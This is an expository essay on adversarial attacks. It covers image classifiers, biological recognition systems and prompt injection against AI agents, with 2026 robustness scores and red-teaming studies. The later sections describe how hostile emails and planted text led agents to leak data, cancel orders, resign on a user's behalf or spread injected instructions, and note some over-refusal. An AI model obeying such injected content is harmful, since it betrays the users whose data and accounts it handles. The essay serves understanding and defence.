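"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on whether networks learn features that help classify images but can be changed by tiny alterations. Each training image was altered slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and was then labelled as that class. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture that is plainly a dog may have the label "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test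 photographs. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that helps a network recognise real cats.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made images that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy, so vulnerability to adversarial attacks comes partly from the training data. Buckner reports that several initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended the findings.

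Unlike the hidden-preference argument, these experiments help explain why changes too small to make an image look unusual can fool a network. They also explain why one altered image can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher has made adversarial examples that do not use these features.

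*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the weakness to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.05 with the directions for 400 other features. Increasing each of those features by 0.1 then raises the "gibbon" reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, although each increase adds only 0.005. In small models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness reduced the overlap. In a standard image network, the experiments tested only whether training for robustness reduced the overlap, so the evidence that overlap causes fragility there is weaker.

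The two explanations can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the fragile features are in the data, a robust network has to ignore some useful information. If the fragility comes from overlapping features, a network with more room to store them might be able to keep that information without becoming vulnerable.

### What robust training has achieved

The most successful general defence is *adversarial training*. At each step, the training program searches for the change within the budget that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none under attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84% and raised accuracy under attack to 44%. On Restricted ImageNet, where the budget was much smaller,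 accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 93% to 90%, while accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 82%.

Much of the remaining weakness came from poor generalisation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on 93% of its training images. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and recovered some of the missing robustness. For one robust training method on the house-number images, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 62% and cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 percentage points to 8.

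More data and larger networks have helped too. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using AI-generated images as additional training data. They projected that accuracy would rise slowly with further scaling and level off at around 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. The last few errors may therefore reflect a flaw in the test, which counts any change within the budget as harmless.

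These figures come from attacks that researchers have tried, and a stronger attack could lower them. *Adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, have broken many defences that first looked effective. A *certified* defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, using randomized smoothing and an AI model that removes noise. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. Changing every value by eight levels gives a Euclidean length about 24 times as large.

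### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A developer can place a small, fast filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts, instead of making the model itself robust. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot protect every possible model. The theorem applies to filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings, although their designers can test the model's responses beforehand.

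For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computation as producing the innocent ones. In signal detection terms, the separation d is close to zero for the filter but not for the model. A stricter filter would therefore reject innocent prompts at about the same rate as harmful ones.

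The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The original proposal relies on the difficulty of working with a large number whose prime factors are secret, so it faces some of the same threats as quadratic residuosity. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that need weaker assumptions and cover slower filters, but in those versions the model cooperates with the attacker.

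Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography that first seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. This history is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it does not show that filters fail on the models people actually use. The theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would need its own safeguards, and that a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model.

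Checking the model's output has limits too. Ball and colleagues proved that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The result matters only when harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Blocking payments to unapproved accounts doesn't require that kind of judgement.

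## Human, monkey and immune recognition under computed attack

People still see a panda in the altered photograph that a network labels a gibbon. Since the brain is a physical system that classifies images, this seems to prove that robust perception is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) make this argument conditionally in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. If we knew that the brain resists a certain class of adversarial examples, engineers could hope to build a mechanism that does the same, but if we knew it doesn't, they might do better to concentrate on containing the damage from attacks.

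The argument holds only if, for almost every photograph, no change within a given size limit would make a person name the wrong object. Everyday experience supports only the weaker claim that people withstand random noise and changes that researchers designed to fool neural networks.

Random noise is a weak test of a perceptual system's robustness. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If a receiver's response to them is roughly linear, a random change typically moves the response only 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, as far as the worst change of the same Euclidean length. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) estimates that people tolerate random changes with a length of up to 30, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. For a linear receiver, the worst change could move the response as far with a length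 of less than 0.1. Human vision is not linear, so this calculation only roughly indicates how much a random test can miss.

An attacker can use a network's internal connections to compute the most damaging change to its input, but can't do this for a living human brain. Researchers instead design the change against a network and test whether it also works on people. If it fails, that may only be because the network was a poor stand-in for the brain.

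### Attacks designed on networks and tried on people

Elsayed and colleagues designed their images to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The changes, of up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, were visible to people. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

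Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the originals. Poorer picture quality could have caused some of this, so the researchers also tested images with each pattern of changes flipped upside down before it was added. Flipped patterns degrade the picture about as much but rarely fool a network. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse on the adversarial images than on the flipped ones. In an experiment of this design, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control.

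People with unlimited time generally saw the right animal. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may correct the error. But the networks they used had no such connections, so people might also be vulnerable to attacks that cannot be found using those networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, for example an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat or, on other trials, more like a truck. People who simply preferred the less distorted picture would have given the same answer to both questions.

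With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the answer the attack favored on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to design the images did so on 85.3%. In these trials, the photograph itself gave no reason to prefer either answer. The human effect is tiny, but it was statistically reliable across 389 people and grew with the size of the change. When people had to classify single images, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

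Some earlier evidence that people and networks agree about adversarial images has not held up well. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined whether people share networks' interpretations of images that fool the networks. Agreement was weak and varied between images. It seemed to come partly from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

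### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain using knowledge of its internal workings. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. On the first day, they showed the monkey photographs along with versions altered to fool a stand-in network. They then retrained the network on the monkey's responses and used it to design the next day's images. This made the smallest image changes 2.7 times as effective between the second and sixth days.

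Those changes had a Euclidean length of 1, equivalent to altering every brightness value by about two-thirds of a level. At that size, people judging whether two images were identical were correct 51% of the time, little better than guessing. Changes of length 2.5 could make a site respond to a photograph from its least preferred category, such as dogs, about as strongly as to its most preferred category. At a length of 10, or nearly 7 levels per value, altered photographs drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like those categories.

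Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The researchers attacked the networks with full knowledge of their connections but attacked the monkey only through an approximate copy. A better copy could only have raised the estimate of the monkey's sensitivity.

An animal's recognition may be robust even if its individual neurons are not. The attack targeted one site at a time, and a decision that draws on thousands of neurons may hardly change when one of them responds wrongly. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across the whole population of neurons or at a later stage. They also raise the possibility that primate recognition is not robust, and propose testing this by refining attacks on behaviour over many rounds, as they did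 with neurons.

Attacking several neurons at once does not defeat this kind of error correction if later stages do not respond to the resulting pattern. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise activity in groups of about ten sites in three macaques, by an amount chosen in advance for each site. On average, they shifted the group's activity in the chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations, when a site's normal range spans about four. Unwanted shifts were about 40% as large.

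The changes were nearly invisible, so the researchers suggested that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same perception. They did not test what the monkeys perceived, and ten sites are a tiny sample of the area's roughly 10 million neurons. They also ran the procedure on a simulated monkey built from the same network that designed the images. The attacks achieved only a fifth of the precision that the fitted copy predicted, even with far more data than the researchers could record from a real animal. Attacks designed on a fitted copy may therefore fall well short of what direct access would allow.

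### Images that change what people report

If units in adversarially trained networks are about as sensitive as primate neurons, images that fool those networks might also fool people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this on 119 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, including dog, bird and crab.

Image changes designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of length 30 designed against an adversarially trained network stopped people from reporting the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, did not work. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result. People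 needed changes about twice as large as a similar network did to be misled equally often.

A length of 30 is large, though. It equals about 20 brightness levels per value, while a standard test allows 8. Guo and colleagues had already warned that with a length above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. Two photographs typically differ by a length of about 130, so the 30 allowed in the 2023 experiment is enough to replace about 5% of a picture completely. The blending test doesn't rule out pasting, because blending spreads the change over the whole picture. If an altered photograph of a dog now also contains a recognisable bird, a person who answers "bird" has not clearly made a mistake.

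Some evidence suggests that smaller changes can also alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks that fooled a robust network with changes of at most 8 levels. The changes "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways. Those images had already fooled the network, so they don't show how many photographs an attacker could alter this way. But people still have an advantage over networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that even the best networks it tested had weaknesses that people handled effortlessly.

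### How molecules fool immune cells

Recognition can fail in similar ways without a brain. T cells, part of the immune system, inspect protein fragments on the surface of other cells. Bhandoola and Harly, in *The PLOS Biology XV Collection*, describe how a T cell can distinguish fragments that differ by a single amino acid and can respond to one foreign fragment among millions of the body's own. In the simplest account, the T cell tells fragments apart by how long they stay bound to its receptors. Fragments that bind long enough to trigger a response are called *agonists*.

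Other fragments, called *antagonists*, bind too briefly to trigger a response but stop the cell from responding to agonists. *A CD4+ T cell antagonist epitope down-regulates activating signaling proteins* describes how small changes to a fragment of HIV can turn it from an agonist into an antagonist. Biologists have proposed that HIV escapes some immune responses this way.

François, Hemery and colleagues (2015), in *Phenotypic spandrel*, proved that antagonists are unavoidable for a broad class of cells that judge binding time regardless of the number of fragments. Suppose that a cell responds when some internal quantity T reaches a threshold Θ:

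1. Fragments with exactly the critical binding time must give T = Θ, however many there are.
2. Take two batches of such fragments together, so that T = Θ.
3. Shorten the binding time of the second batch slightly. T falls below Θ, because shorter binding gives a weaker response.
4. The first batch alone would still give T = Θ. Adding the second, slightly weaker batch has therefore silenced the cell.

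The proof assumes that T changes smoothly and that the cell applies the same rules to all fragments. A cell that measured the longest single binding time would have no antagonists. T cells seem unable to do this because they can measure only totals, such as the number of occupied receptors.

Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, connected antagonism to attacks on classifiers using a model called *adaptive proofreading*. When a fragment binds, its receptor begins a series of chemical steps, and it returns to the start if the fragment leaves. The number of receptors that reach step n is proportional to τⁿ, where τ is the binding time. Reaching a late step, N, activates the cell. Reaching an earlier step, m, disables an enzyme that activation requires. If Lᵢ fragments have binding time τᵢ and all fragments attach at the same rate, the output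 is

T = Σ Lᵢτᵢᴺ / Σ Lᵢτᵢᵐ.

With only one kind of fragment, the quantity L cancels out and the output T equals τᴺ⁻ᵐ, so the cell measures only the binding time τ. In a mixture, the quantities no longer cancel, and weaker fragments can lower the output.

The simplest version has N = 1 and m = 0, and its output is the average binding time. Rademaker and colleagues applied a standard attack on image classifiers to it, which shifts every input slightly in the most harmful direction. In this model, that means filling the empty receptors with fragments that hardly bind. Suppose that 300 receptors hold agonists and 30,000 are empty. If the attack fills the empty ones at 1% of the normal binding rate, with binding times close to zero, the output falls by about half. Many tiny changes add up, as they do across the background pixels of an altered image.

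Proofreading protects against this attack because fragments that bind very briefly rarely reach step m. In the example below, 100 agonists bind for 6 seconds each, and the cell responds to anything that binds for more than 5 seconds. The figures are the binding times implied by the cell's output.

| N and m | Agonists alone | With 1,000 fragments that bind for 0.1 seconds | With 1,000 fragments that bind for 3 seconds |
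|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 and 1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The last version, which best matched the T cell experiments, is almost unaffected by the weakest fragments, but fragments that bind for 3 seconds still stop it from responding. Proofreading also makes attacks harder to find. When m was above 2, a gradient-following attack took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps to reach the threshold as when m was below 2.

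### The defence and its cost

Rademaker and colleagues tried the same idea on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Before the network sees an image, each brightness value x, from 0 to 1, becomes

x⁵ / (x⁵ + 0.5⁵).

A background pixel that an attacker raised from 0 to 0.2 then falls to 0.01, and the attack no longer works. As with rounding, digits that are mostly black and white lose little detail, but a photograph would lose more.

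An attacker can get around this filter by changing a few pixels completely. The researchers therefore averaged neighbouring pixels as a second defence and attacked the combination. They could still push digits to the border between two classes, but the resulting images were ambiguous to people too. One image on the border between 6 and 9 looked like a 5.

T cells face a similar tradeoff. The body selects developing T cells partly for their sensitivity to some of its own fragments, and stronger proofreading would reduce that sensitivity. Antagonism can also be useful. *Engineering TCR-controlled fuzzy logic into CAR T cells enhances therapeutic specificity* (2025) describes T cells given an artificial receptor to attack tumours. The researchers used inhibition between the natural and artificial receptors to reduce the harm these cells did to healthy tissue in mice.

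### From small changes to meaningful ones

For the smallest changes, human vision supports the hope of building something better than an ordinary network. Changes of 2 levels that sway a network most of the time barely affect people, at least with the attacks tried so far. But this doesn't prove that human vision is robust, because nobody has refined an attack on human judgement with anything like the access available for a network. The monkey recordings also give little reason to think that individual neurons have a source of robustness that adversarial training has missed. If the brain has one, it may lie in how it combines the neurons' responses.

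The premise covers only changes that leave enough evidence of the truth in the image. A receiver can withstand these changes by giving less weight to faint or irrelevant details. That strategy offers no protection against a large, meaningful change that removes the evidence or adds convincing evidence of something false. In both the T cell model and the digit classifier, filtering out faint disturbances left the receiver vulnerable to inputs that resembled genuine signals.

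*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question, even for neural networks, whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that leave the network's label the same. A person who correctly identifies every subtly altered image may still be fooled by a forged invoice.

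## How AI agents hold up against hostile content

An AI agent reading a forged invoice has a harder job than a classifier looking at an altered photograph. The classifier only has to identify what the photograph shows, while the agent also has to work out which words are instructions and who they come from.

A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of *tokens*, the short pieces into which software divides text. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, told a conference in June 2026 that nothing reliably enforces a boundary between these parts (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to rank the user's words above a web page's, but this ranking is a learned tendency that the right wording may overcome.

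Nor does a perturbation budget limit the attacker, so developers cannot certify an agent as safe in the way that researchers certify image classifiers.

When an AI agent misreads hostile content, it can act on the mistake. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became known in 2025. A crafted email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

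### Scores from 2026

OpenAI measures two kinds of attack. In a *direct* injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An *indirect* injection comes from a third party, as did the email that made the Atlas agent resign on its user's behalf.

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol, which runs the paid versions of ChatGPT, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%.

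The attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the model adapts its attacks by observing each response and revising. It learned by playing against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still completing their original task.

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), states that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% on indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red to train these models as well as to test them, so they may have become better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting hostile content in general.

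Gray Swan, an outside company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests earlier in the year. The attacks could not adapt to Astra, but the test allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario and counted a scenario as lost if any attempt worked. Astra lost an estimated 8.5% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%.

Digital Applied (2026) cites a June test in which adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time while it was writing code, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

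| Model | Attack | Adaptive? | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct, by GPT-Red | Yes | Average per attempt | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect, by GPT-Red | Yes | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, by GPT-Red | Yes | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, from Gray Swan's contests | No | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Injection during coding | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

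The rows are not a ranking, because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting all differ.

Evidence on Google's Gemini models is thinner. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, built around long office tasks, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its claim also implies that Carbon withstood the attacks in other known benchmarks.

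The public contests bring in far more people than a developer could employ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contests also cover *jailbreaks*, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, so these rates do not measure prompt injection alone. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

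### From one attempt to many

A resistance of 97.13% sounds high, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt failed 97.13% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.9713ⁿ.

That is 50% after 24 attempts and 95% after 100. At Astra's 99.79%, an even chance would take 330 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose that an agent is vulnerable in only 5.74% of scenarios, and that half of all attempts succeed in those scenarios and none succeed in the others. The agent's average resistance is then 97.13%, but an attacker who makes 24 attempts in every scenario will succeed at least once in only 5.74% of them.

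Repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, more likely to succeed, but much more slowly than if each attempt had been independent. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, without additional safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

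Assuming that attacks are independent can also make an agent look safer than it is. A capable attacker learns from each failure, so his twentieth attempt may be much better than his first, but the average success rate counts both equally. Once he finds an attack that works, he can reuse it, and the average then understates his chances.

Results for one kind of attack may not carry over to another, either. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. In trials where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the specified unauthorised action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time and Astra never. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 11% is no better an estimate of everyday risk than 2.87%.

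The same model can look very weak in one test and very strong in another. In Anthropic's test, 78.6% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge to make an email agent running on the same model reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The agent's instructions told it never to reveal credentials based on an email, and getting the secret was the attackers' only goal. An agent with a broader job could not follow such a simple rule.

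### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues from several AI companies and universities re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the originally published results, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences. They designed new attacks for each defence, using automated search, training by trial and error, and human contestants. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

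The earlier tests had mostly used attacks written without the defence in mind, as had earlier tests of defences for image classifiers. The study is strong evidence against trusting a fixed test, but weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026, because it tested particular published defences and developers have since trained their models on much stronger attacks.

A newer case suggests the problem with fixed tests remains. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which an automatic check replaces many requests for the user's approval. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that system and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. Weeks earlier, Schneier (2026),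 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, had pointed to the progress of Anthropic's newest model.

Rehberger set up a situation in which a series of reasonable steps led the agent to run the attacker's code, without telling it to do anything harmful. This is a different problem from a planted instruction, because an agent that knew exactly who had written every instruction might still have been deceived by the situation.

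OpenAI gave its "dots", agents that run continuously and read incoming email without waiting for a request, a tougher test. In one version, the agents received 16,600 malicious emails from GPT-Red mixed with harmless ones. In another, GPT-Red refined a single email over many rounds, using the agent's responses as feedback, and made 2,638 attempts in 100 series. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in either version.

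If those 2,638 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.11%. But the attempts in each series refine the same email, so it is safer to count the 100 series as the trials. On that count, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% per series.

Human testers did find weaknesses in the dots. OpenAI changed the rules on when the agents must ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says the remaining known attacks typically need a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and that many are hard to reproduce. In an earlier comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, but GPT-Red evidently does not find everything that people can.

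### The attempt to harden Go programs

The board game Go is a cleaner test of whether a defence can last, because its rules are fixed and there is no doubt about who won. The best programs learn by playing against themselves, so they have trained against an opponent from the start. They also play far better than any person, so they should be robust if skill brings robustness.

AI agents do not hold up against hostile content. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games. The adversary won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing good Go. Its most reliable method was to lead KataGo to form a ring of stones and then fail to detect that the whole ring could be captured. A strong amateur player learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

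In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend such programs. They studied a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the trap, put another through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and trained a third with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring trap.

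This is good evidence for the third of the four claims, that exploitation can persist after a receiver adapts. The program had learned to recognise particular examples of the trap without fully learning the idea behind them. However, the attackers could train against a copy of the program that never changed, and play as many games as they liked without being detected, which few criminals can do.

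### Size, training and time to think

Training language models against attacks has made them much better at resisting them. An early version of GPT-Red, an automated attacker, discovered a type of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has used successive automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and reports that each release resisted GPT-Red better than the one before.

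Some of this resistance extends beyond the attackers used in training. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if all its failures came from the held-out attacker, it resisted about 95% of that attacker's prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had built the set from attacks designed to beat its older models.

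Greater size alone seems to do much less. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. But in the next generation, Sol did better than Luna. GPT-6 Luna's failure rate of 4.20% is also higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's, although the test may have become harder in between.

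In a Gray Swan contest that Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. A model's robustness had little correlation with its size, general ability or the computation it used for each answer. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. For the same amount of computation, training models against attacks protected them much more than making them larger. This training did carry over better to unseen attacks in larger models.

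The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning protects models from attacks. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that many attacks succeeded less often when models had longer to reason, with success rates often falling close to zero. There were exceptions, particularly where the rules were ambiguous. Later that year, Tong Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models less robust if an attacker could access the intermediate steps. Extra steps give a model more chances to detect a trick, but they are also places where an attacker can interfere.

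A score could also improve only because the model has become stricter. In signal detection terms, training might have shifted the model's threshold for accepting instructions without making it better at telling genuine instructions from fakes. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that GPT-Red's training left the models' ordinary abilities intact and did not make them refuse legitimate requests. But OpenAI also acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, and 鲍 reports that the GPT-6 models sometimes mistook ordinary obstacles in OpenAI's tests for prompt injections.

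### Many copies of one receiver

Someone attacking a popular AI agent is in a much better position than an African cuckoo trying to fool a drongo into accepting its egg. The cuckoo cannot know which drongo's eggs its own will resemble, and fooling one drongo helps it little with the next. But millions of people may be using the same AI model, so an attack that works on one agent may work on many others. The attacker can also buy access to the model, test attacks in private, and send out only the one that worked.

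When AI agents share a model, an average failure rate can hide large differences between attacks. Suppose an attacker sends one email to a million agents, each with a 2.87% chance of being fooled. If the agents varied as much as individual animals do, about 28,700 would be fooled, and the number would be nearly the same every time. If they were identical, most emails might fool hardly any of them and a few might fool most, and the attacker would only need to find one of those few. In practice, agents with the same model still differ in their instructions, tools and users, so even a well-rehearsed attack will fail on some.

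OpenAI demonstrated this kind of rehearsal on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, to get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

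Attacks can also transfer between models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on freely downloadable models that also worked on commercial chatbots whose workings they could not inspect. In Zou's later contest, successful attacks also often carried over to other models and tasks. The adversary that beat KataGo could beat other Go programs too. Using several different models therefore protects a company less than varied eggs protect drongos. Language models may share weaknesses for the same reason image networks share fragile features.

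A successful attack might spread by itself. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers found planted text that could make agents pursue the attacker's goal and copy the text into the emails, files and messages they produced, where other agents would read it. The tests took place in simulated environments, so they show that such spread is possible but not how far it would go among real agents with different users and safeguards.

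Repeated attempts are often cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The second of the four claims, that an adversary can afford to find fooling inputs, was therefore true of some leading models in July 2026 but was not shown for others. These estimates cover only jailbreaks, and the cost of a prompt injection may be quite different.

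Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. The public email challenge generated so many messages that Google suspended an account. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts on a live target risks a similar response, and so has good reason to practice elsewhere first.

Defenders of AI agents have an advantage of their own, because when a developer retrains a model, every user can have the improved version almost at once. OpenAI published the Astra card in September, its update on Sol and Luna in October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. By contrast, the reed warblers of Wicken Fen took about a decade to adjust their defences, and a new inherited defence would take generations to spread.

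Whether fast retraining is enough depends on how quickly new attacks appear. OpenAI says that as it scaled up GPT-Red's training, it kept finding new attacks that broke existing models, and then trained later models to resist them. This resembles Krakauer and Johnstone's simulation, in which each exploitable bias soon disappeared and another took its place. But OpenAI can look for weaknesses before its adversaries do. So far, the remaining weaknesses seem to be getting rarer and harder to find, at least for GPT-Red.

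### Whether anyone expects a solution

The organisations that study prompt injection mostly doubt that anyone will eliminate it. OpenAI expressed this doubt when it described the attacks on Atlas, and the Astra card calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the problem was far from solved and that no browser agent was immune. It added that even a 1% attack success rate would be a meaningful risk.

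In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. In SQL injection, an older attack, a hacker types database commands into a form that should contain only data. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database which parts are commands and which are data, but the agency pointed out that language models have no such internal division.

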